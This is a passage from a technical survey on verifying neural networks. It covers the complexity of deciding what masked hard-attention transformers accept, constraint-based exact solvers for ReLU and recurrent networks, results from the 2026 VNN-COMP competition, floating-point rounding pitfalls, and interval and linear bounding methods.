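| Sälzer and colleagues | none | periodic | softmax or average-hard | in NEXPTIME |
| Sälzer and colleagues | none | arbitrary | softmax or average-hard | decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Bergsträßer and colleagues | past or future | none | unique-hard | EXPSPACE-complete |

The results agree because of masking. In the word aaa, all three positions start with the same vector, and without masking their vectors stay equal in every layer. Under strict future masking, the first a has nothing to attend to and the second can attend to one a, so a single layer can give them different vectors. The next layer can separate the second from the third. The alphabet and the period then no longer limit the number of different vectors, which can grow exponentially with the size of the model.

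Unique-hard attention alone does not have this effect. Without masking, two positions with the same symbol attend to the same position, so their vectors stay equal. The output then depends only on the last symbol and on the order in which the symbols first and last occur. If such a model accepts anything, it accepts a word with at most two copies of each symbol.

### Boolean RASP

The hardness proof uses Boolean RASP (B-RASP), a small programming language from the paper *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*. A program is a list of properties, each of which is true or false at every position of the word. The list starts with one property per symbol, such as $Q_a$, which is true wherever the word has an a. Each later property is either a Boolean combination of earlier ones at the same position or the result of an attention step:

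$$P(i) := \blacktriangleright_j\,[\mathrm{mask}(i,j),\ \mathrm{score}(i,j)]\ \ \mathrm{value}(i,j) : \mathrm{default}(i)$$

This step selects the rightmost position j that the mask permits and for which the score is true, or the leftmost such position if the triangle points left. P(i) is the value for that position, or the default if no position qualifies.

For the demand that every a is later followed by a b, one step is enough:

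$$W(i) := \blacktriangleright_j\,[j<i,\ Q_a(j) \lor Q_b(j)]\ \ Q_a(j) : 0$$

W(i) is true if the most recent a or b before position i is an a, meaning a request was waiting. On acbc, its values are 0, 1, 1, 0. The program accepts if the last symbol is b, or if the last symbol is c and W is false at that position.

The "since" operator of LTL works the same way. To evaluate "φ since ψ" over the earlier positions, an attention step selects the most recent position where ψ is true or φ is false, and returns the value of ψ there. All positions after the selected one satisfy φ, so the formula holds if ψ is true at the selected position. Otherwise, φ is false there, so no earlier position can make the formula true.

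B-RASP programs, masked unique-hard transformers and LTL formulas can be translated into one another, and all three define exactly the star-free languages. Alsmann and colleagues report that positional encodings extend this class to properties that also refer to positions modulo some number.

### A counter made of separators

Bergsträßer and colleagues begin with a program that accepts only words of the form

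$$0000\,a_1\#\,0001\,a_2\#\,0010\,a_3\#\cdots\#\,1111\,a_{16}\#$$

in which each pair of consecutive letters comes from a list of permitted pairs.

The program needs all four digits of a block at the block's separator #. One attention step finds the most recent digit before a position. The next step attends to that digit and copies the first step's result from there, which is the preceding digit. Four such steps retrieve the whole number.

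Another step attends from each separator to the previous one and checks that the number has gone up by 1. For 0101 followed by 0110, it compares these digits:

| Digit, counted from the right | Previous block | Current block | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 becomes 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 becomes 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | none |

The check succeeds if, for some k, digit k changes from 0 to 1, all digits to its right change from 1 to 0, and all digits to its left stay the same. Similar steps compare neighbouring letters and check that the counter starts at 0000 and ends at 1111. The program accepts if a last step finds no earlier violation.

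The shortest accepted word has 16 blocks of six symbols, or 96 symbols. With N digits it has $(N+2) \cdot 2^N$ symbols, while the program grows only polynomially with N. An LTL formula or a diagonal SSM can do at least as much, as the formulas about blocks in the previous section showed.

### Rows of tiles

The counter becomes more powerful when it starts again at zero after reaching its maximum. Each pass through the numbers is then a row with $2^N$ columns, and a word can have any number of rows. Each block holds a column number, a tile and a separator. With N = 1, for example, the word

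$$0\,t_1\#\,1\,t_2\#\,0\,t_3\#\,1\,t_4\#$$

describes a row with the tiles $t_1$ and $t_2$ and a second row with $t_3$ and $t_4$.

To compare tiles in the same row, the program attends to the previous separator. To compare a tile with the one in the same column of the previous row, it attends to the most recent separator with the same column number. In the example, the separator after $t_3$ has column number 0, so the program attends to the separator after $t_1$. For N = 20, tiles in the same column of consecutive rows are over 23 million symbols apart, but the program still compares them in one step.

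LTL has no short equivalent of this step. The score compares the digits at position i with those at position j, whereas each part of an LTL formula describes one position at a time. The obvious LTL formula therefore needs a separate clause for each of the $2^N$ column numbers.

A transformer can test whether two column numbers are equal with an ordinary dot product. If $x_k$ and $y_k$ are the digits at the two positions, the score

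$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} \big(x_k y_k + (1-x_k)(1-y_k)\big)$$

counts the digits that agree. For column 01, it is 2 for another 01, 1 for 00 or 11, and 0 for 10. A small penalty excludes positions that are not separators. If no earlier separator has the right number, the head selects one that only partly agrees, so a ReLU network afterwards checks the digits and uses the default value if they differ.

As in the triangle of tiles, each row can describe a Turing machine's tape after one more step, but here the tape has exponentially many cells. Deciding whether such a tiling exists is EXPSPACE-complete, so satisfiability for these transformers is EXPSPACE-hard. The triangle of Sälzer and colleagues gave only NEXPTIME-hardness because its transformer has to number every position in the word, and a limited number of bits can distinguish only exponentially many positions. The transformer here numbers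 only the columns and reuses the same numbers in every row.

The shortest witness can be doubly exponentially long. Bergsträßer and colleagues take a Turing machine with $2^n$ tape cells that fills them with zeros and then counts up in binary until every cell contains 1. This takes at least $2^{2^n}$ steps, and each step needs its own row in the tiling. The transformer that checks the tiling has size polynomial in $n$, but the shortest word it accepts has at least $2^{2^n}$ symbols, which is about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ for $n = 6$ and $1.8 \times 10^{308}$ for $n = 10$.

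### From a transformer to a temporal formula

The matching upper bound relies on unique-hard attention copying a single vector rather than averaging. Averaging over N positions produces fractions with denominator N, so longer words need more bits. Under unique-hard attention, the scores only determine which vector a head copies, so each layer lengthens the numbers by a limited number of bits, regardless of word length. Bergsträßer and colleagues conclude that all values have polynomially many bits, even if the weights are arbitrary rational numbers and the model never rounds.

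Only exponentially many vectors can therefore occur. For each layer and each vector v, the translation constructs an LTL formula that is true exactly where the layer outputs v. Suppose a head uses strict future masking and breaks ties to the right. It attends from a vector u to a vector a exactly when this formula holds:

$$\varphi_u \land \big(\,\mathit{lower}\ \mathsf{S}\ (\varphi_a \land \neg \mathsf{P}\,\mathit{higher})\,\big)$$

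Here *lower* and *higher* are true at positions whose vectors score lower or higher than a for the query from u, and P means "previously". Both temporal operators refer only to earlier positions. Every position after the selected one must score lower, because a later position with an equal score would be selected instead, and no position before it may score higher.

In the attention example from the first section, a and b score 1 and c scores 0, so the formula for attending to an a is "c since a".

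The procedure translates the whole transformer into an LTL formula of at most exponential size. Checking whether an LTL formula is satisfiable takes memory polynomial in its length, so the procedure takes exponential memory overall. To decide whether two transformers are equivalent, it translates both and searches for a word that satisfies only one of the formulas.

The best previous translation could produce a formula of doubly exponential size, but even the new one is impractical as it stands. If each vector holds eight 16-bit numbers, there are $2^{128}$ possible vectors, each with its own formula in every layer. An implementation would have to build formulas only for the vectors that can occur.

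### How large equivalent models must be

Succinctness measures how small a description of a language can be. The transformers that check the counting machine are far more succinct than other models of the same languages:

| Description of the same language | Size |
|---|---|
| Masked unique-hard transformer | polynomial in n |
| LTL formula | at least exponential in n |
| Recurrent network or SSM with fixed precision | at least exponential in n |
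| Finite automaton | at least $2^{2^n}$ states |

All the lower bounds follow from the length of the shortest witness. If a finite automaton accepts anything, it accepts a word with fewer symbols than it has states, so an automaton for one of these languages needs more than $2^{2^n}$ states. A recurrent network with B bits of state is an automaton with at most $2^B$ states, so B must be at least $2^n$. A satisfiable LTL formula of size s is true of some word with at most about $s \cdot 2^s$ symbols, so s must also be exponential in n.

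The gaps for LTL and automata cannot be any larger, because every transformer of this kind can be translated into an LTL formula of at most exponential size, and a standard construction then gives an automaton of at most doubly exponential size. In the other direction, LTL formulas can be translated into transformers with only polynomial growth, and star-free automata can be translated into transformers with at most exponential growth. Recurrent networks can also recognise languages that are not star-free, such as the set of words with an even number of a's.

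Even a succinct transformer uses more memory as its input grows, because it keeps vectors for all earlier positions, whereas a recurrent network's state stays the same size.

### An easier kind of tie-breaking

The hardness proof needs only strict future masking with ties broken to the right. If every layer breaks ties to the left instead, satisfiability is in NEXPTIME. The same holds for strict past masking with ties broken to the right.

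With future masking and leftmost ties, a head can find the first separator in the word but not the most recent one, so the construction above fails. The translation to LTL uses "previously" but not "since". If a formula with only this operator is satisfiable, it is true of some word whose length is polynomial in the length of the formula. The transformer's formula can be exponentially long in the size of the transformer, so if the transformer accepts any word, the shortest word it accepts is at most exponentially long, and a nondeterministic algorithm can guess it.

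### Softmax attention after rounding

Softmax can imitate hard attention if the model's weights make the scores large enough. If one score exceeds another by 10, the lower one gets less than 0.00005 times the attention weight of the higher one, which rounds to zero with eight bits after the binary point. Ties are harder to handle. The counter has to select the most recent of many separators with equal scores, but softmax divides the attention weight equally among them.

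Li and Cotterell (2025) show in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* that fixed-precision transformers with softmax attention, strict future masking and no positional encodings recognise exactly the languages that temporal logic can define using "previously" but not "since". A finite automaton for such a language never returns to a state after leaving it. These transformers therefore cannot recognise the language in which every a is later followed by a b, because its automaton has to alternate between the states "clear" and "waiting". They cannot even recognise the set of words that end in a.

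Evaluating "previously" is itself not trivial, because the weights round to zero when too many positions match. For example, suppose that attention works only if at most one earlier position matches, and that a property φ is true at positions 1, 3 and 5:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Head 1 finds an earlier φ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mark: φ holds and head 1 succeeded | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
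| Head 2 finds an earlier mark | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Either head succeeded | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Head 1 fails at positions 4 and 5 because two earlier positions match. But this failure keeps the number of marks small, so head 2 can find them. The last row is correct at every position.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) shows how to convert any transformer of this kind into an exponentially large formula that uses only "previously". The shortest witness is therefore at most exponentially long, and satisfiability is in NEXPTIME. Some shortest witnesses are that long, since one layer with p bits can accept exactly the words with at least $2^p$ a's. These results require rounding inside attention. If the model rounds everywhere except there, satisfiability is undecidable even for two layers.

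The order of rounding matters too. Li and Cotterell round the attention weights before using them, but an implementation may keep separate running sums of weights and values and divide at the end. Suppose floating-point numbers have three significant bits, so that 8 + 1 rounds back to 8. If all scores are 0, every symbol adds 1 to the sum of weights, which stops at 8. If a has value 1 and b has value −1, the sum of values rises with each a and falls with each b, staying between −8 and 8. The head therefore contains a small counter that can return to earlier values, which is impossible in a language defined by "previously" alone.

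Nowak and colleagues prove that softmax transformers that add floating-point numbers in the ordinary left-to-right order can recognise languages outside the "previously" class in this way, but only star-free ones. They therefore cannot count modulo any number, whatever their depth or width. Their satisfiability problem is in EXPSPACE by the table argument above. The hard-attention proof does not give a matching lower bound, and Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how succinct softmax transformers can be.

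Many models also contain local attention, in which each position attends only to a few positions just before it. Li and Cotterell (2026), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers*, prove that adding it to global softmax attention adds the operator "yesterday". Models with both kinds of attention are stronger than models with only one, but weaker than full LTL. With a and b as opening and closing brackets, they can recognise repetitions of ab, but not all balanced brackets nested up to depth two. The block counters that made satisfiability PSPACE-hard for SSMs need only "yesterday" and "previously", so satisfiability is probably PSPACE-hard for these hybrid transformers as well.

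Limiting input length does not make the question easy, even for tiny models. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) proves that deciding whether a model rejects every input in a specified set is coNP-complete for future-masked, finite-arithmetic transformers with two attention layers and one head per layer.

### Whether trained models contain such counters

Li and Cotterell also tested their theory on trained networks. They trained softmax transformers without positional encodings on words of up to 40 symbols and tested them on words of 41 to 500 symbols, with five random seeds and three learning rates. For comparison, they trained LSTMs on the same tasks. The best runs had these accuracies:

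| Language | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Words with a given first symbol | 100% | 100% |
| Words with a given last symbol | 64.8% | 100% |
| Balanced brackets, depth at most 1 | 87.7% | 100% |
| Balanced brackets, depth at most 2 | 83.4% | 100% |
| Parity | 52.1% | 100% |

The transformers were perfect on all five test languages that the operator "previously" can define and on none of the others. Rounding does not explain the failures, because the networks used 32-bit numbers and the words were short enough for attention to cover every position. Li and Cotterell note that more permissive theoretical models can recognise some of the languages on which training failed. The poor result for the last symbol is particularly relevant here, because the hard-attention counter has to find the most recent separator repeatedly.

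Positional encodings let transformers do much more in theory, at least up to a fixed length. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) includes a construction that turns any finite automaton into a hard-attention transformer with r + 2 layers and one head per layer. The transformer is correct on all words of up to $2^r - 1$ symbols, so 22 layers are enough for about a million symbols. Training does not necessarily find such solutions. In Li and Cotterell's experiments, neither sinusoidal nor rotary positional encodings made up for the absence of local attention.

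Large language models do better on some of these tasks. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) reports tests of Gemini, Claude and GPT models on programs that update variables. The models did well when variables received a fixed value once or when later assignments overwrote it. Accuracy fell sharply as programs got longer when a variable's new value depended on its old one, as in x = x + 5, or came from another variable. On the hardest tasks, accuracy dropped to near zero.

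Overwriting a value and checking the tiled rows are both star-free tasks. The models' success at overwriting suggests that the "previously" class is too narrow a description of what large models do in practice. But the long witnesses require much more, because the transformer must compare column numbers correctly at every separator of every word. A trained model that makes occasional mistakes would probably accept a much shorter word that contains an error, and a search might find that word quickly.

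Bergsträßer and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether transformers can learn such succinct solutions. They suggest looking for classes of transformers that cannot encode large counters, since these might be easier to verify.

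## Exact solving: networks written as constraints

Satisfiability is in NP when input length is limited, so solvers built for other hard problems in NP can search for a witness. We write the network, the input property and the output condition as constraints on variables. Any solution is a witness, and if the solver proves that none exists, no permitted input makes the network give that output.

### One neuron, two cases

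A ReLU neuron adds its weighted inputs and a constant to get a number x, and outputs y = max(0, x). The equation for x is linear, and linear programming solves systems of linear equations and inequalities in polynomial time. The maximum is not linear, but it splits into two linear cases. Either the neuron is active, with x ≥ 0 and y = x, or it is inactive, with x ≤ 0 and y = 0.

A binary variable z can choose between the cases. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, describe the usual encoding. If x lies between −2 and 3, the constraints are

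$$x = y - s,\quad y \ge 0,\quad s \ge 0,\quad y \le 3(1-z),\quad s \le 2z,\quad z \in \{0,1\}.$$

If z = 0, then s = 0 and so y = x. If z = 1, then y = 0 and x = −s. Linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers form a mixed-integer linear program.

The constants 3 and 2 must cover every value that x can take, or the encoding leaves out some of the network's behaviour. These constants are guaranteed to exist only if the input property bounds every input. Tools compute them with interval methods, and tighter constants make the search faster. A mixed-integer solver first lets z take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. At x = 0, where the true output is 0, the relaxed constraints above allow outputs up to 1.2. Constants of 30 and 20 would allow outputs up to 12. If the relaxed program has a solution with a fractional z, the solver tries z =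 0 and z = 1 separately.

A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combines a search through logical cases with a procedure for one mathematical theory, here linear arithmetic over the real numbers, and needs no binary variables. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues added ReLU constraints directly to this theory. Their solver lets a candidate solution temporarily violate some ReLU constraints, repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a neuron into its two cases only if the repairs keep failing.

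Encoding words requires separate binary variables, one per symbol at each position, and exactly one variable at each position must be 1. The vector for the position is then a linear combination of the symbols' vectors. A word of ten symbols from a vocabulary of 50,000 requires 500,000 such variables. Most tools avoid this by allowing every vector within given ranges. A proof for the ranges covers all words whose vectors lie inside them, but a counterexample may be a vector that doesn't correspond to any word.

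### Splitting two neurons into cases

Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, give an example with one input x and the output relu(x) + 2 relu(−x). Suppose x is at most 5, and we want to know whether the output can reach 20. The two neurons give four cases:

| relu(x) | relu(−x) | Permitted x | Output | Can it reach 20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
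| active | active | x = 0 | 0 | no |
| active | inactive | 0 ≤ x ≤ 5 | x | no |
| inactive | active | x ≤ 0 | −2x | yes, at x = −10 |
| inactive | inactive | x = 0 | 0 | no |

The witness is x = −10. If the input property also required x ≥ −9, the third case would give at most 18. All four cases would then fail, which would prove that the output never reaches 20.

A network with n ReLU neurons has up to 2ⁿ cases, but a solver rarely checks them all. If x lies between 1 and 5, the first neuron is always active and the second always inactive, so the solver doesn't need to split either one into cases. When a few choices contradict each other, many solvers also record that combination and skip every case that contains it.

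### NP-complete even with one hidden layer

Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that reachability for ReLU networks is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange agree with the result but found and repaired gaps in both halves of the proof, first in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021).

To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues guessed an input and ran the network on it. But inputs are real numbers, and their argument did not rule out that every witness has too many digits to write down in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which case applies to each neuron, then use a linear program to check in polynomial time whether some input fits these choices. If a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one of polynomial size, so short witnesses exist.

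The hardness proof turns a Boolean formula into a network whose inputs are near 0 for "false" and near 1 for "true". Katz and colleagues tried to exclude values in between with the gadget relu(ε − x) + relu(x + ε − 1), where ε is small. Its output was supposed to be from 0 to ε only if x was within ε of 0 or 1. But at x = ½ both terms are 0, so the gadget does not exclude this value.

The repaired construction needs only one hidden layer. For the formula "X or Y or not Z", the network computes

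$$N(x,y,z) = |x-\tfrac12| + |y-\tfrac12| + |z-\tfrac12| - \mathrm{relu}(z-x-y),$$

where each absolute value is a sum of two ReLU neurons, as in |x − ½| = relu(x − ½) + relu(½ − x). All inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the question is whether N can equal 3/2. The absolute values add up to 3/2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. The last term subtracts something only if the formula is false. Thus N(1, 0, 1) = 3/2, while N(0, 0, 1) = ½ because the formula is false there, and N(½, 0, 0) = 1 because ½ is not a truth value. A formula with more clauses gets one such last term for each clause.

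The problem also stays NP-hard when every weight and constant is either 0, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number. It can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons is at most a fixed k, since there are then at most $2^k$ linear programs to solve.

### Unrolling a recurrent network

A recurrent network reuses its neurons at every symbol, so the number of cases grows with the length of the input. To unroll the network for T steps, we make T copies and connect each copy's state to the next copy. The result is an ordinary feed-forward network that takes all T symbols as a single input.

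A network with one ReLU neuron in its state has up to $2^T$ cases when unrolled over $T$ steps. With eight such neurons, the limit rises to $2^{8T}$, or about $10^{48}$ for 20 steps. Jacoby and colleagues report that the only general method before theirs, by Akintunde and colleagues, used unrolling.

Their running example has the same update as the request counter from the first section, $h_t = \max(0, h_{t-1} + x_t)$, but each input can be any real number from −3 to 3. The question is whether the state can reach 16 within five steps. Unrolling gives five neurons and 32 cases, and the state cannot exceed 15 in any of them.

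### Invariants instead of copies

An inductive invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. In the example, the state before step t is at most 3(t − 1), and this settles the question without unrolling:

1. Before step 1, the state is 0, which satisfies the condition.
2. If the state before step t is at most 3(t − 1), adding an input of at most 3 gives a state of at most 3t, so the condition also holds before step t + 1.
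3. Before step 5, the state is therefore at most 12, so after that step it is at most 15.

A solver can check the second and third points on a single copy of the network, with the old state and t as extra inputs. Each check involves one ReLU neuron, regardless of the step limit.

Jacoby and colleagues' tool, RnnVerify, finds an invariant by searching for bounds of the form α(t − 1). With α = 2 the second check fails, because a state of 0 and an input of 3 give a new state of 3, which exceeds the bound of 2. With α = 4 the check succeeds, but the bound only guarantees that the state stays below 20. For a single neuron, a binary search between such values finds a suitable α. In a layer with several memory neurons, each bound depends on the others, so the tool finds them together by solving a mixed-integer program.

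For their largest test, Jacoby and colleagues trained six networks of about 220 neurons each, with two to eight memory neurons in the recurrent layers, to recognise 20 speakers. They ran 2,850 queries, covering 25 inputs and lengths from 2 to 20 steps. Each query tested whether the top speaker stayed ahead of the runner-up when every coordinate could change by up to 0.01 at each step. RnnVerify proved 1,919 of them, or 67 per cent, with a median time of 5.4 seconds over all queries. The other 931 remained undecided, because the invariant can include states that the network never reaches. A proof does not rule out a switch to one of the other 18 speakers, since the queries did not check them.

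On a smaller network, RnnVerify took 2.5 seconds to answer a query covering 180 steps, while the unrolling tool had not finished after 24 hours. But RnnVerify proved fewer claims as sequences got longer, because its bounds on the neurons' values keep growing with t, even though the actual values usually do not.

An invariant that does not depend on $t$ covers inputs of every length. If the update were $h_t = \max(0, h_{t-1}/2 + x_t)$, the state could never exceed 6, because 6/2 + 3 = 6. Such an invariant can prove that a network rejects every word in an infinite set, which unrolling cannot do. However, the undecidability results imply that no algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every true claim.

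### What attention adds

A ReLU network multiplies only by fixed weights. In attention, the query and the key both depend on the input, so each score is a sum of products of variables. Softmax then exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, and the resulting weights multiply values that also depend on the input. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, identify two difficulties that earlier verification methods had not faced: nonlinear operations that combine several uncertain quantities, and outputs that depend on several positions.

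Division is the easiest of these problems, since y = a/b can be rewritten as yb = a when b is positive. Products are harder, but Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison. For statements that also contain the exponential function, Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved that an algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture, a statement in number theory, is true. Even where algorithms exist, their worst-case running time is far too long for a network with thousands of such terms.

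A finite vocabulary simplifies the first layer. Without positional encodings, the score for a given pair of tokens is a constant, and the binary variables for the tokens can select it. The product p of two binary variables u and v can be encoded with the linear constraints p ≤ u, p ≤ v, p ≥ u + v − 1 and p ≥ 0. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion ordered pairs, and from the second layer on, the vectors depend on the whole word.

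*Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) studies transformers that avoid the exponential by using sparsemax, a piecewise-linear alternative to softmax. For two scores, sparsemax gives the first position the weight ½ + (s₁ − s₂)/2, cut off at 0 and 1. The remaining products make verification a mixed-integer program with quadratic constraints, which existing solvers accept. Liao and colleagues used this program to compute the largest input change that leaves a lane departure warning system's output intact, and found that transformers were not always more robust than simpler networks. The results are exact for sparsemax models but do not carry over to softmax.

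We can also keep softmax and approximate its exponential with straight line segments. Between 0 and 1, a single line through the end points differs from eˢ by up to 0.21, while four segments of equal width differ by less than 0.02. Each extra segment adds cases to the search. If the constraints include the approximation error as a margin, a proof also holds for the original model, but we have to confirm any witness by running it through the original model.

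Some calculations within attention can be solved exactly. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) computes the smallest possible weighted sum of softmax outputs when each score can vary independently within its own interval. For example, let two positions have the values 0 and 1, and let both scores lie between 0 and 1. The output is smallest when the position with value 0 has score 1 and the other has score 0, which gives 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. In general, the minimum occurs with each score at either the top or the bottom of its interval. The calculation took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per trial in experiments with small attention layers. In a real transformer, the scores depend on the same word and cannot vary independently, so the result for the whole model is only a bound.

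Quantised models, which store numbers in a few bits, can be encoded exactly throughout. Every bit becomes a true-or-false variable, every operation becomes a logic circuit, and a solver for Boolean formulas searches for a witness. An exponential with an 8-bit input is a table of 256 entries. Multiplication needs a larger circuit, with 64 "and" gates for two 8-bit numbers plus the circuits that add up the results. For ten tokens and keys of length 64, the scores of a single attention head take 6,400 multiplications, or about 410,000 "and" gates. The formula also describes the rounding, provided it follows the same order of operations as the program.

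### Results from the 2026 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared tools every year since 2020. In 2026, the organisers ran all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. Tools gain 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 benchmarks with 3,618 instances.

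The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It splits neurons into cases, but in most cases it calculates linear bounds on a graphics processor instead of solving a linear program. In second place was Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The following benchmarks give an idea of the sizes involved:

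| Benchmark | Task | Parameters per network | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| SAT ReLU | encoded Boolean formulas | 100 to 35,000 | 100 of 100 |
| safeNLP | sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ViT | image classification by transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| cGAN | image generation | 500,000 to 68 million | 20 of 21 |
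| VGGNet16 | image classification | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

ACAS Xu was the test case for *Reluplex* in 2017, when queries took from seconds to days and some never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 instances within the limit of 116 seconds per instance. SAT ReLU uses the kind of network found in NP-hardness proofs, with formulas of up to 100 variables, and four tools solved every instance. The formulas are random and fairly small, so this result does not contradict the theory, but it shows that a solver can decide a 100-variable instance without trying all $2^{100}$ assignments.

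Parameter count alone is a poor predictor of how hard an instance is to verify. The cGAN networks are large but have only five inputs, so a tool can divide the input ranges into small boxes instead of splitting neurons. Some VGGNet16 instances allow changes to only one pixel.

None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe contains a recurrent network, although several of the tools support recurrent networks. SafeNLP concerns text, but its networks do not read sequences. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a vector of 30 numbers, and the tools verify only the network that classifies this vector. A proof therefore does not cover the language model, and the 662 counterexamples are vectors that may not correspond to any sentence.

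The ViT networks are real softmax transformers, but they have two or three layers and read each image as a sequence of 4 or 16 patches. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has about 1,600 times as many parameters. The ViT networks classify only about 60 per cent of unmodified images correctly. The specification allows each colour value to change by 1/255.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 ViT instances, but this result may be unreliable. The organisers usually do not know the right answer, and they count a claimed proof as wrong only if some tool finds a valid counterexample. The designers of this benchmark had already removed the images for which a standard attack finds a counterexample. On two other benchmarks, the organisers penalised ACT for ten incorrect results. The competition aims eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

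The benchmark smart_turn_multimodal may also involve a sequence model, because its name matches *Smart Turn Multimodal*, a model with about 20 million parameters that uses sound and video to predict whether a speaker has finished. Two tools solved all 50 instances, but every answer was a counterexample, so the benchmark provides no proof about a model of this size.

### When a proof over real numbers fails for the program

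Most of these methods treat the network as a function on real numbers, but the program that runs it rounds after nearly every operation, so a claim proved about the function can be false for the program. For example, the network relu(x + 1) − relu(x) outputs exactly 1 for every real x ≥ 0, so a solver can prove that its output never falls below ½ on that range. But 32-bit floating-point arithmetic cannot represent every whole number above 16,777,216. At x = 16,777,216, the sum x + 1 rounds back to x, and the program outputs 0.

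The result also depends on the order of operations, as described earlier, and this order can vary between processors and software versions.

The solvers also round. The implementation of *Reluplex* uses floating-point arithmetic, and mixed-integer solvers accept values that are almost whole numbers. If a solver treats z = 0.999999 as 1, the constraint y ≤ 1,000,000 · (1 − z) for an inactive neuron allows y = 1 where the true output is 0. This is another reason to make the constants in the encoding as small as possible.

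Before 2026, VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that violated the specification by up to a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a claim while another refuted a slightly different one, and both answers could count as correct. The organisers now require the input to satisfy the specification exactly, and they run the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output misses the condition by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its answer no longer counts against a tool that claims a proof. This makes the checking of counterexamples reproducible, but it does not test whether proofs over the real numbers also hold when the program rounds its arithmetic.

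One remedy is to prove a stronger claim over the real numbers. If rounding can change a score by at most 0.001, a proof that the real-valued score stays more than 0.001 below the threshold is enough. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, accounts for rounding in its own bounds when it runs on an ordinary processor. Another remedy is to verify the program's code directly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) presents a collection of networks written as complete C programs, each with a known correct verdict, for testing general software verifiers. The International Competition on Software Verification has included this collection since its 2026 edition.

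## Bounding the output without solving exactly

An exact solver may have to check exponentially many combinations of neuron states. Abstract interpretation takes less computation. It computes a set that contains every output the network can give on the permitted inputs, and possibly some it cannot. If no output in this set counts as acceptance, the network rejects every permitted input.

The method is sound because the set contains every output the network can produce, but it is incomplete. If the set contains an accepting output, either the network accepts some input, or the set is too large and the failed proof is a false alarm.

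### From intervals to shared error terms

The simplest sets are intervals. Suppose a network reads a number x between −1 and 1, outputs relu(x) − x/2, and accepts if the output is at least 0.8. The output equals |x|/2, so it never exceeds 0.5 and the network rejects every input.

Interval arithmetic bounds each part separately. Here relu(x) lies between 0 and 1 and x/2 lies between −½ and ½, so the output lies between −½ and 1½. This range includes 0.8, so the proof fails. The upper end cannot be reached, because relu(x) = 1 requires x = 1 while x/2 = −½ requires x = −1.

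Linear bounds keep the output's dependence on x. On this range, the line ½x + ½ lies above relu(x), and every line αx with α between 0 and 1 lies below it. Replacing relu(x) with the upper line shows that the output is at most ½x + ½ − ½x = ½, which proves rejection. The lower bound on the output depends on α. It is 0, the exact minimum, when α = ½, but only −½ when α = 0 or α = 1.

In a deeper network, the verifier bounds each nonlinear function by two lines and substitutes backward from the output until only the input remains. For an upper bound, it uses the upper line where a coefficient is positive and the lower line where it is negative. The result is a linear function of the input with some vector of coefficients w. Its largest possible change depends on how the specification measures changes to the input:

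| Distance | What it limits to ε | Largest change of the linear function |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | the change in each coordinate | ε times the sum of all \|wᵢ\| |
| ℓ2 | the straight-line distance | ε times the length of w |
| ℓ1 | the sum of the changes in all coordinates | ε times the largest \|wᵢ\| |

This backward method is called CROWN, and α,β-CROWN builds on it.

A zonotope instead describes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of error terms ε₁, ε₂ and so on, each between −1 and 1. Its range is the centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute coefficients (Winninger, Urban and Wei, 2025, *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation*). In the example, x = ε₁, and relu(x) becomes ¼ + ½ε₁ + ¼ε₂, where ε₂ covers the space between the lines ½x and ½x + ½. Since x/2 is also ½ε₁, subtracting it cancels the ε₁ term and leaves ¼ + ¼ε₂, which lies between 0 and ½. The textbook *Introduction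 to Neural Network Verification* (2021) has an example in which two parts of a network cancel to exactly 0 in this way.

### Multiplying two uncertain numbers
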